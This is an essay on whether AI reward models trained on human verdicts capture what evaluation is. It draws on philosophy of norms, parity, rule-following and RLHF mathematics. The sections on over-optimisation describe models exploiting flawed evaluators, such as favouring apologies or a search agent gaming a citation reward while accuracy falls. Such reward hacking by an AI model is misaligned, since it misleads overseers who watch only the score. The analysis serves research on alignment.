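# Whether AI systems trained on human evaluations can share the practice of evaluating

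## What makes an evaluation more than a report of preference?

An evaluation is a judgement that something is good, bad, better or worse in some respect, for example that a proof is elegant, a court sentence unjust or a poem weak. In fields such as criticism, refereeing, teaching and law, people evaluate together by arguing over cases, correcting one another and training newcomers to judge. Over the past decade, developers of AI systems have gathered large numbers of human judgements and trained models on them. They gather mostly verdicts, which are the results of evaluations (accept or reject, A over B, a score out of ten) without the reasons. A learned evaluator is a model that has learned from human verdicts to produce its own. When such a model agrees with people, it may have acquired much of what people do when they evaluate, or very little beyond the verdicts.

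We can see what there is to acquire by comparing three remarks about the same poem: "I like this poem", "most editors would accept this poem" and "this poem is good".

Someone who says she likes a poem is reporting on herself. Unless she is lying or fooling herself, there is little for anyone else to correct. A friend who dislikes the poem does not contradict her, and she need not give the friend a reason for liking it. Someone who says "Most editors would accept this poem" is predicting what other people would do. The prediction can be false, and we could test it by sending the poem to fifty editors and counting how many accept it. The speaker need not have read the poem or have a view of it, and she can add without contradicting herself that the editors would be wrong.

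A speaker who calls a poem good takes on more than one who says she likes it. She can be wrong about the poem even if she is sincere and most readers agree with her. She owes reasons that concern the poem, such as that the line breaks work against the syntax or that the closing image adds something. The number of people who admire the poem is at best indirect evidence that it is good. She also makes a claim on other readers, since anyone who calls the poem bad now disagrees with her, and at least one of them has something to reconsider. Suppose a friend objects that the last stanza merely explains an image that the earlier ones had built. She can still reply, "Well, I like it," but she is then reporting her preference and no longer claiming that the poem is good.

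The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003, revised 2023) draws a similar distinction between beauty and food. On its account, an expert on food knows what will please a certain kind of palate, and a person with very unusual tastes is not at fault. The majority of people can be wrong about beauty but not about food. Kant held that whoever judges a thing beautiful demands agreement from everyone. The entry also offers a pared-down version, on which some judgements of beauty are correct and others incorrect, or at least some are better than others. This version allows that some comparisons between very different works have no right answer.

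AI researchers tend to call all of this "preference". Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that a preference, mathematically, is just an ordering of two options. The ordering can represent a disposition to choose one option, a liking for it, or a judgement that it is better all things considered. A rater (a person whose verdicts are collected as data) who picks poem A over poem B may be expressing any of these, and the dataset stores "A over B" in every case. In practice, raters typically answer narrower questions, such as how well a response follows its instructions. An answer to that question is already an evaluation of how good the response is as a thing of its kind, even if the dataset is labelled "preferences".

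Not everyone accepts that evaluations of art are more than preferences. Ducasse argued in *Tastes Cannot Be Disputed* that choosing a standard of taste is ultimately an expression of personal preference, so sophisticated critics have no more to dispute about than naive ones. Beardsley disagreed in *Tastes Can Be Disputed*, pointing out that people in such disputes give reasons for calling the work good or bad. The sceptics also have some survey evidence. In work from 2012 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Cova and Pain asked people directly about correctness in aesthetic judgement and used the answers to question whether people making such judgements aim at correctness at all. The encyclopedia replies that answering a survey question about correctness is theorising, and that people's theories often conflict with their conduct. It gives the example of a beginner in moral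 philosophy who declares every moral view equally correct and then condemns people who disagree.

The reply is persuasive, but it comes close to making the thesis untestable by questionnaire. Records of how people argue about poems would be better evidence for either side. The contrast between the three remarks can still hold even if Ducasse is right about where standards come from, because people who share a standard can make judgments that are wrong by that standard and can ask one another for reasons.

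### Norms, regularities and practices

A norm is a standard by which a performance or judgement counts as correct or incorrect. A regularity is a pattern in what people do, and it only makes a performance usual or unusual. Chess players very often open by advancing a central pawn, so opening with a rook's pawn is odd but legal. Moving a bishop along a rank is illegal because the rules require bishops to move diagonally, and it would be illegal even in a club where nobody had noticed the mistake for years.

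The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected to theories that explain law by habits and threats. In Segatti's summary, the objection is that such theories cannot distinguish behaviour that merely converges and repeats from behaviour that complies with a social rule. The difference shows mostly when someone deviates, because people who accept a rule criticise whoever breaks it and cite the rule as their reason. Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, finds the same pressure to follow rules in ordinary talk, where a speaker who calls a leopard a tiger invites correction even if everyone understood which animal she meant.

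A record of behaviour can almost completely hide the difference between what the rules forbid and what people merely avoid. In an archive of a million chess games, an illegal move and a legal move so bad that nobody has ever played it would both appear zero times, but a player knows that the arbiter would stop only the illegal one.

Chess is an easy case because it has a rule book and people with the authority to apply it. Poetry has neither, but it does have a normative practice, a shared activity whose members apply, teach, enforce, dispute and revise standards. Editors reject poems, workshop teachers mark up drafts, reviewers criticize prize decisions, and critics a generation later argue that the taste of the whole period was mistaken.

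The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1981), in *The Nature of the Virtues*, gave an influential account of such activities, with a narrower definition. A practice, for him, is a complex, socially established and cooperative activity with standards of excellence that partly define it. In trying to meet those standards people achieve goods internal to the activity, and they extend both their own powers and their conception of what the activity is for. Chess, farming, architecture, physics and painting qualify. Tic-tac-toe, planting turnips and bricklaying do not. (Queueing, whose norms people enforce with some passion, would presumably fail as well.)

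To explain what an internal good is, MacIntyre imagines a clever seven-year-old who doesn't particularly want to play chess but badly wants candy. An adult offers the child fifty cents' worth of candy for a weekly game and the same again for a win, and plays so that winning is difficult but possible. The child plays to win, but as long as candy is the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if it will work. MacIntyre hopes that the child will in time come to play for the particular kind of analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity that chess offers, and cheating would then be the child's own loss.

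The candy is an external good, as prestige, status and money are for adults. People can always get such goods in other ways. The goods become some individual's property, and typically the more one person has, the less there is for others. Internal goods are available only through chess or another game of that specific kind. When someone achieves them, the whole community engaged in the practice benefits, as painters did when Turner transformed the seascape.

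MacIntyre holds that people can recognise the internal goods of a practice only through the experience of taking part in it, and that those without this experience are "incompetent thereby as judges". For painting, he relaxes the condition somewhat and admits people who do not paint but are willing to learn systematically what the painter has to teach. Both versions of the condition are contestable, because the strict one disqualifies most of the audience for any art and the looser one depends heavily on what counts as learning.

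MacIntyre is more convincing about how newcomers begin. They have to accept the authority of the best standards so far and recognize that their own performance falls short. A listener who will not accept that she cannot yet judge Bartók's last quartets will never learn to hear them. But the standards are open to criticism, and the goals of a practice change over its history, so a beginner who defers to the standards can later help to change them.

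Practices also depend on institutions. MacIntyre distinguishes practices, such as chess and medicine, from the institutions that sustain them, such as chess clubs and hospitals. Institutions must deal in money, power and status to sustain a practice, and this can lead them to corrupt it. A literary magazine is one such institution. Even if its editors care only about poems, page limits, subscribers and the usefulness of a famous name on the cover will influence their decisions.

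### Four ways of sharing a practice

Suppose a poetry magazine trains a model on 10,000 of its editors' past decisions, each a poem labeled "accept" or "reject". The editors then judge the next 100 poems without seeing the model's output. They accept 50, and the model agrees with them on 90 of the 100. That is a good score, quite possibly as good as two of the editors would reach with each other. If the editors had accepted only ten, a model that rejected everything would have done as well. Whether the model shares their practice depends on which of four things one means by that.

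The plainest is giving the same verdicts. The model does so on nine poems in ten, and anyone with the two lists can check.

One might instead mean giving those verdicts for the relevant reasons. An editor turns a poem down because its argument collapses halfway through. A model might reject the same poem because of its length, or because it uses phrases that were rare among the poets the magazine used to print, and the score would still be ninety. The archive does little to prevent this, because it contains no reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preference data in general has this problem, since an ordering captures what people chose but not why. It imagines a community in which one person defends free speech because it enables truth-seeking and another wants limits on harmful speech because dignity and safety come first. The two could debate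 and refine these positions. But if a system registers only that one group ranks free speech above content moderation and the other does the reverse, a reasoned disagreement looks like a difference in taste. The magazine's archive can also make disagreement look like agreement, because it records the same verdict for an editor who found a poem too plain and one who found it too ornate.

Evaluating also involves answering for a verdict. If a poet writes back to ask what was wrong, an editor can give her reasons, defend them, or concede that she misread the second stanza and change her mind. If she handles such letters badly for long enough, her colleagues will stop trusting her judgement. Schlangen distinguishes norm conformance, which is behaving as a norm requires, from norm participation, which is treating the norm as a reason that one can offer, request and challenge.

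In the most demanding sense, sharing the practice of evaluating means helping to extend and revise the standard. At some point, an editor had to decide whether prose poems counted as poems and, once she accepted them, what would make one good. Earlier decisions about sonnets could inform her answer, but she also had to argue for it, and later editors could dispute it.

People often have some of these four without the others. A critic from a rival school may read carefully and give reasons that the editors would all recognise as relevant, yet disagree with the magazine about forty poems in a hundred. A new assistant answers for every rejection she signs but has no say yet in what the magazine looks for. An editor who retired last year would still reach the same verdicts for the same reasons, but poets can no longer hold her to them. We have little reason to expect a machine to acquire all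 four together. It might only match verdicts, or it might give relevant reasons on request but have no part in what happens when those reasons turn out to be bad.

The difference matters in practice because researchers now build learned evaluators to guide other models and to judge work. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model that learns judgement from community feedback and uses it to guide a second model in proposing research ideas. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) proposes aligning evaluators of research with the record of what each field published and where, for cases with no checkable answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that imitating human judgements may be enough for most everyday situations, but they expect questions far from past human experience to require reasoning that someone can validate. If a poem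 reaches the magazine in a form its editors have never had to judge, the 10,000 decisions may contain very little that is relevant to it.

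## What does a model learn from human verdicts?

The poetry magazine's archive held one decision for each poem. Developers of language models more often collect comparisons, in which a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. They use these comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good responses. They then sample pairs of responses from that model and use raters' choices between them to train a reward model, a learned evaluator that scores responses. Finally, they train the language model further so that its responses score higher.

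The reward model gives each response a number, r. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the gap between two numbers into the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the negative log-likelihood, which is the sum, over all recorded verdicts, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each verdict. A verdict assigned a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the sum, and one assigned 10% adds 2.30.

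Suppose four raters compare two poems and three of them prefer A. The model's scores for the poems start out equal. Each verdict pulls the gap between the scores towards the poem it favours, with a strength equal to the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite verdict. Every pull therefore starts at 0.5, and the gap widens in A's favour because three verdicts outweigh one. As it widens, the pulls towards A weaken and the pull towards B grows. They balance when the model gives A a probability of 0.75, because the three pulls of 0.25 towards A then equal the single pull of 0.75 towards B. The gap is then ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10.

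The model has learned to forecast how raters divide over these poems. Of the three remarks about the poem, such a forecast is closest to "most editors would accept this poem". A real reward model is also a neural network that reads the text, so it can score poems no rater has seen. Since the verdicts came without reasons, it may rely on any feature that helped it forecast them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

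### What one number leaves out

Suppose two populations of raters judge the same pair. In the first, 60% always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. In the second, each rater picks A 60% of the time. In both cases 60% of the verdicts favour A, so training produces the same score gap between A and B, ln 1.5 or about 0.41. The gap therefore doesn't show whether raters disagree with one another or are individually unsure. Asking each rater the same question twice would show the difference, because everyone in the first population would repeat their answer, but only 52% in the second would (0.6² + 0.4²).

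In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this a case of hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects the raters' verdicts but is not part of the reward model's input, such as a rater's identity or the criterion she had in mind. They imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which slightly benefits most customers but seriously harms those who need the money.

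The verdicts don't record the size of either effect. Suppose that four in five customers gain 1 point of benefit from reading something else and none from the grant information, while the fifth gains 10 points from the grant information and none from the alternative. On average, the grant information is worth 2 points and the alternative 0.8. But four in five comparisons favor the alternative, so the grant information's score is ln 4, or about 1.39, lower.

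Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned scores in such cases rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by the average share of comparisons each one wins. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a model flexible enough to fit them. Because the scores follow a voting rule, raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences, as voters sometimes do.

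The Borda count also determines what happens when preferences run in a circle. Suppose three equally large groups of readers rank three poems. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of all readers then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these figures, the scores would have to drop by ln 2 from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A, which is impossible. Since each poem wins half of its comparisons on average, all three get the same score, and the model predicts an even split on every pair. This is hardly a flaw in the fitting procedure, since no ranking could respect all three majorities. But the equal scores lose information that is clear from the three rankings, namely that the groups have conflicting tastes, because three identical poems would also get equal scores.

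### Options that are on a par

Some comparisons are hard even for a single judge who has all the facts. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) compares a career as a corporate lawyer with a career as a philosopher, described so that neither is better than the other. If the lawyer's salary rises by $1,000, the legal career is better than it was, but it still does not seem better than the philosophical one. If the two careers had been equally good, the slightest improvement to one would have made it better than the other. So they were not equally good, although neither was better. Chang argues that such options can still be comparable through a fourth relation, besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being "on a par".

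We can apply the same test to a reward model. Suppose poems A and B have equal scores, and A+ is poem A with one clumsy line fixed. If A+ scores higher than A, it must score higher than B by the same amount. So if three in four readers prefer A+ to A, the model must predict that three in four will prefer A+ to B. But readers who were torn between A and B may be just as torn between A+ and B, because the clumsy line wasn't what made the choice difficult.

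Collecting that third comparison would not solve the problem. Suppose readers divide evenly on A and B, divide evenly on A+ and B, and prefer A+ to A by three to one. The scores that best fit these verdicts put A+ about 0.34 above B and B about 0.34 above A. The model then predicts that 58% of readers will prefer A+ to B and 58% will prefer B to A, when the actual share is 50% in both cases. It also predicts that 67% will prefer A+ to A, when 75% do.

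Equal scores only forecast an even split, so the reward model isn't wrong merely because one poem is better. But the example shows that its forecasts can be wrong as well. And in RLHF, developers use the score as more than a forecast, since they train another model to increase it.

Philosophers disagree about what the small-improvement case shows. Some hold that one career must be better or the two must be equal, and that we cannot tell which. Chang replies that someone who has tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea can surely know that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee either. Others suspect that "better" is vague in such cases, and Chang grants that the small-improvement argument does not rule this out by itself. She uses a second argument to show that the options are comparable. She imagines a series of sculptors,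 each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one so bad that Mozart is plainly more creative. If no tiny step can make a comparable pair incomparable, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Boot rejects that premise and concludes that the small improvements point to incomparability instead.

This dispute matters less for a reward model than one might expect. The scores have a complete ranking to approximate if the difficulty is only ignorance, but parity, incomparability and vagueness all rule out such a ranking. Under any of those three, a single scale misdescribes the options however much data goes into it. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) states formally that a single reward function assumes that of any two options, one is better or they are equal.

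Chang's other objection concerns what goes into the scores. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she argued in a February 2025 lecture that designers pursue evaluative ends through non-evaluative proxies, and that no such proxy can stand in for a value across a wide range of circumstances. Her example is a hiring algorithm that looks for the best candidate by matching CVs against those of current staff, and so marks down good applicants who do not resemble them. The objection fits this algorithm better than it fits RLHF, which uses people's judgements of what is better as its data. It regains some force when the reward model scores new text, because the model may be responding to length or to an apology. Chang would prefer systems that process "evaluative facts themselves", but it is hard to see how a machine could access such facts without relying on somebody's judgements.

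### Can richer models keep what the score loses?

Engineers' simplest reply is to record who gave each verdict and train a model that predicts each rater separately. Such a model could distinguish the divided population from the wavering one, and it could reproduce all three rankings in the circular case. Somebody would still have to decide how much each rater's judgement counts when the system has to pick a single response, but that decision would be visible, whereas under Borda count the developers make it without noticing.

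Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model estimates a spread of possible scores for each response. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters judged how helpful and honest responses were and others judged whether responses avoided complying with harmful requests. The method detected that the dataset mixed two objectives, and its uncertainty was high where they conflicted. Marking down responses with uncertain scores also made the model much less likely to favour the output of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round an AI system's safeguards.

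Knowing the spread of scores for each response is still not enough for the small-improvement case. Suppose half the readers give A a 0 and B a 10, while the other half give A a 10 and B a 0. Everyone gives A+ one point more than A. A and B have the same spread, half zeros and half tens, so any comparison that uses only the spreads must treat A+ against A the same as A+ against B. But every reader prefers A+ to A, and only half prefer it to B. A model of individual raters would get this right, but it would not help with a single reader who finds two poems on a par. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that giving each option an interval of values instead of a single number is incompatible with parity as well.

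Developers can also keep separate scores for qualities such as imagery, form and argument. To choose between poems, they must then either weight the scores and add them up, which produces a single number again, or discard only the poems that another poem beats on at least one score and matches on the rest. Wang shows that the second method settles little. It keeps both a great poem with one clumsy line break and a dull poem with none, although any editor could easily choose between them, and it cannot distinguish equally good options from incommensurable ones.

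Raters could have a "neither" button, but "neither" might mean "equal" or "on a par", and finding out which would take a follow-up question with one option improved. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes Chang's one-year effort, using toy models, to build systems that flag a hard choice and hand it to people. A hiring committee, for example, would say which values matter in the case at hand, and its answer would shape how the algorithm behaves afterwards. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang maintains that the way the options compare is never enough to make it permissible to settle a hard choice by flipping a coin. Wang sees nothing wrong with picking arbitrarily between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. Whichever of them is right, a system needs to recognise a hard choice before it can treat it as one, and equal scores do not identify it.

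### Asking for facts and asking for judgements

All of this assumes that the raters answered the question the developers wanted answered. Suppose a school forbids meals with a high sugar content and wants a model to enforce the rule. The developers could show raters photographs of meals, ask whether each has a high sugar content, and count every "yes" as a violation. Or they could show raters the rule and ask whether each meal breaks it. One would expect the two methods to give the same labels.

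Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that they do not. The researchers wrote four codes, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features. The dog code, for example, prohibited large dogs. The researchers collected 2,000 images or short texts for each code, and 20 online workers labelled every item in each of two conditions. In the descriptive condition, workers said whether each feature was present without seeing the code, and the researchers recorded a violation if a worker said yes to any feature. In the normative condition, workers read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

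Workers in the descriptive condition, who judged features, more often gave answers that amounted to a violation. The average difference in the share of workers giving such answers was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and below 8 points for clothing and comments. The share of items on which the two groups differed significantly ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals, and it reached 63% among meals whose features workers disagreed about a good deal.

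The gap between the descriptive and normative labels remained in a third condition, where workers knew the setting but not the rule. This suggests that the gap did not arise just because the descriptive workers lacked context, such as whether an outfit was for an office or a party, which can change whether it shows a lot of skin for the setting. It also does not seem to arise just because three yes-or-no questions give workers three chances to find fault. For 11 of the 12 features, workers in the normative condition were also less likely to report the feature itself, and in a smaller check it made no significant difference whether they judged the violation before or after the features.

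The difference between the two kinds of labels carried over to models trained on them. Balagopalan and colleagues trained one set of models on the descriptive labels and another on the normative labels, then tested both against normative labels for new items. The descriptively trained models were less accurate and predicted violations where people had found none. On average, the loss of accuracy was as large as if the researchers had corrupted 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarded 50 to 95% of the data. For forum comments, replacing the descriptive labels with normative ones improved accuracy by 5.5%, while using a larger language model improved it by 2.1%.

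The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging somebody. Wrongly finding a violation may harm a dog's owner, while wrongly calling the dog large only misdescribes it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, and the owners were imaginary. The researchers measured the size of the effect using invented codes and a single pool of online workers.

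*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), the closest later work, puts paired descriptive and normative questions about 697 scenarios to language models instead of raters, to see whether the models' answers diverge. The descriptive questions ask which outcome is likely. The study tests how models handle the distinction, but it does not replicate the labelling experiment. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that language models' judgements of whether someone had broken a rule depended on both the rule's wording and its purpose, as people's judgements do. Together with the 2023 result, this finding suggests that the descriptively trained models were harsh because of the question the raters had answered, not because machine judgement is inherently harsh.

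### What would a mistaken label be?

Balagopalan and colleagues treat the normative labels as correct because the aim is to automate the judgement that people would reach. Someone has to decide which labels are correct before any model can count as accurate. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of how well people and language models classify evaluative language in TED talks, used one senior linguist's labels as the standard, so an annotator who disagreed with the linguist was wrong by definition.

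The same is true within training. The loss measures the distance between the model's forecast and the recorded verdict, so an error is always the model's failure to match the label. Suppose that, of the four raters, only the fourth noticed that poem A was plagiarised. With the gap at ln 3, her verdict adds 1.39 to the loss and each of the others adds 0.29. The loss would be the same if she had pressed the wrong button by mistake. If she had missed the plagiarism too, the model could have fitted the data better. This would also be true if the labels came from citation counts or journal tiers instead of raters.

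Statisticians can account for rater error by treating labels as noisy evidence. In one model that Siththaranjan and colleagues discuss, each option has an underlying value, which raters perceive with some random error. A label is wrong if it disagrees with that value. With enough labels the errors average out, and an AI system trained on fallible raters' labels may well judge better than any one of them. Developers can also estimate how reliable each rater is and give more weight to the more reliable ones.

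The labels could be evidence of what the same rater would say on a better day, or of what most raters would say, and more data of the same kind can answer either question. Treating them as evidence that the poem is good requires the additional assumption that the raters' errors do not all lean the same way. If every rater is a little too impressed by long poems, averaging ten thousand ratings gives a very precise estimate of a biased opinion. Estimating raters' reliability from their agreement has a similar weakness. The woman who spotted the plagiarism would look like the least reliable of the four because she disagreed with the other three.

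In some fields there is an independent check. A program can verify a formal proof, and researchers can then measure how often raters were wrong about proofs and in which direction. Editors have no such program for poems. What they have is further argument, in which someone points out the borrowed stanza and the other three change their minds. A model that treated feedback as open to correction would need something to play that part. (Whether past verdicts fix a standard to be right or wrong about in the first place is a harder question.)

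### Training against the evaluator

So far the reward model has only predicted verdicts. In the last step of RLHF, another model learns to produce whatever scores well, which makes small faults in the scores matter much more. An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why. A model can give three replies to a prompt, with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and at first it gives the worst one only 2% of the time. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that only the worst reply has, so the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

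| Optimisation | Share of best reply | Share of middling reply | Share of worst reply | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Moderate (λ = 0.1) | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Strong (λ = 0.02) | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Moderate optimisation mostly moves the model from middling replies to the best ones, and quality improves. Strong optimisation finds the rare replies that the reward model overrates. The average reward rises throughout, so someone who watched only the reward would think training was going well.

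Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more verdicts than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, and optimised language models against the proxies. As optimisation went on, the gold model's scores for the language models' responses first rose and then fell.

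They measured how far the optimised model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − β log d)

and for best-of-n sampling, where one generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, it followed

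R = d(α − βd).

Here α reflects how much the optimisation gains at first, and β reflects how quickly the gains turn into losses. The second curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the form of this curve using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with n at 60,000. Larger proxy models and more data gave better curves, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but in these experiments it did no more than stopping early would have.

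Gao and colleagues' analysis also bears on the idea of labels as noisy evidence. They show that if the proxy were simply the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, the gold score would be lower than the proxy predicted but would never fall as the proxy score rose. It did fall, so the proxies' errors were not of that kind. The experiment is limited because its "true" quality scores also came from a learned evaluator. It measures how far a proxy diverges from that evaluator under optimization pressure, but not how far the evaluator already diverged from human judgement.

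Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the pattern in models trained on scores from written rubrics. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

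Over-optimisation can also occur when the evaluator isn't learned from people. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose developers wrote the reward by hand, with points for searching, for citations and for correct formatting. The agent searched a lot and produced citations that looked well grounded. Its reward stood at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers dropped from 26.8% to 19.9%. Over-optimisation is therefore a risk whenever a fixed measure that is only partly right becomes a target.

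Human editors face this pressure too. Suppose poets hear that a magazine likes poems that end with a bird, and the next season forty submissions do. The editors notice. They may decide that the ending is no longer evidence of a poem's quality, or that they had always been too easily pleased by birds and had accepted some weak poems because of them. Either way, they read the next batch differently, whereas a fixed reward model would give the fortieth poem as much credit for its bird as the first.

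Developers can collect new verdicts on the model's latest outputs and retrain the reward model, but over-optimisation persists under repeated rounds of RLHF, according to work by Wolf and colleagues cited in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026). That paper offers a way to predict how a repair to the reward model will change behaviour before the training run. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* automates part of the work by adjusting the reward model throughout training. The adjustments use the internal states of the model being scored, which differ measurably when that model is exploiting the reward.

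This last method comes closest to what the editors do, and it may well detect exploitation sooner, since literary fashions can mislead a whole generation of editors. But it relies on a statistical signature that its designers had already linked to bad outputs. The editors had no such signature when birds began appearing in the poems, so they had to reread the poems and ask what the bird was doing there.

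## Do past verdicts settle how to judge the next case?

When the editors reread the poems that ended with birds, they changed some of their verdicts, and they could fairly claim to be applying the same standard as before. It is unclear what makes that claim true, because many different standards would have produced the same finite set of past decisions. If nothing determines which of these standards is theirs, neither the editors nor a model trained on their decisions can use the record to show that the next verdict is correct.

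Wittgenstein raised this problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), mainly in sections 185 to 242. He imagines a pupil who has learned to continue a number series when told to "add 2". The pupil does well up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers that he is going on in the same way. Pointing to the earlier numbers doesn't help, because they also fit the rule "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". In section 201 Wittgenstein states the paradox: "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because every action fits the rule under some interpretation.

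Saul Kripke gave the best-known version in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You say 125. A sceptic tells you that the answer should be 5, given what you have always meant by "plus". He suggests that you meant "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

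Every sum you have ever done fits this definition. The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 make 125, and that you remember your past sums perfectly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, he asks what fact about you made it true that you meant plus, and how that fact shows that you ought to answer 125. If you say that you learned to add by counting two heaps of marbles and then counting them together, he will reply that perhaps by "count" you meant "quount", which gives the usual result only for small heaps.

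### Good poems and quood poems

We can build the same case for "good poem". Suppose no poem in the magazine's archive has more than 300 lines. Call a poem "quood" if it has at most 300 lines and is good, or if it has more than 300 lines and rhymes. An unrhymed poem of 320 lines now arrives, and the editors want to accept it because it is good. The sceptic says that they have been accepting quood poems all along and should reject this one. All 10,000 past decisions fit both "good" and "quood". If the editors point to their written guidelines, which ask for precise images, he will offer a similar reading of "precise".

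The poem differs from the sum in two ways. The sum of 68 and 57 is fixed whatever anyone means by "plus", so the sceptic can only ask which function the word stood for. Nothing similar fixes the verdict on a poem, so the editors have to work out both what their standard was and what it requires here. The rival standards can also be reasonable ones that people actually hold, whereas nobody has ever used quaddition. One editor may have admired the short poems for their economy, and another for how much detail they held. They agreed on every poem in the archive and now disagree about the long one, yet each can honestly claim to be judging as before.

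A model trained on the archive will also score the long poem. The score depends partly on the archive and partly on how the model and its training method extend patterns to new cases. If two models fit all 10,000 decisions but disagree about this poem, we cannot determine from the archive which is right.

### Dispositions and mistakes

A natural reply is that the editors' standard includes how they would have judged poems they never saw. If the long poem had arrived last year, they would have accepted it, so their standard was "good" and not "quood". Philosophers call this the dispositional account. On its simplest version, what someone means by "plus" is the function whose values she is disposed to give.

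Kripke objects that dispositions are finite as well. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them, and the sceptic can define a new quus that differs from plus only for those numbers. The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that even a glass has unlimited dispositions. It would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before getting there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reports Paul Boghossian's answer that the glass would be the same kind of object there, whereas a person who could add such numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. She would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with that brain, but we don't conclude from this that she has the potential to be world champion.

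Kripke also objects that people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that she means addition and gets it wrong. But if she means whatever function fits her dispositions, she means some other function and 28 is correct. Jared Warren, who defends the dispositional account, counts only the answers she would give in normal conditions, when she is clear-headed and nothing interferes with her thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that anyone could describe these conditions in a way that excludes every quus-like function without adding that she means addition. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, argue that some dispositions that interfere with following a rule are fairly permanent and belong to the person herself, so we cannot treat them as masking her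 real disposition.

Both objections apply to a trained model, but the one about mistakes matters more. A model can only take in texts up to a certain length, but no magazine needs a verdict on a poem of a billion lines, whereas mistakes are a practical problem. The reward model that learned to favour apologies is disposed to give apologetic responses high scores. If its standard is whatever it is disposed to output, it has been applying the standard "good or apologetic" correctly. We can't explain the scores by tiredness or distraction, because the bias is in the model's parameters along with everything else it learned. To call the high scores mistakes, we need a standard that doesn't come from the model's own behaviour.

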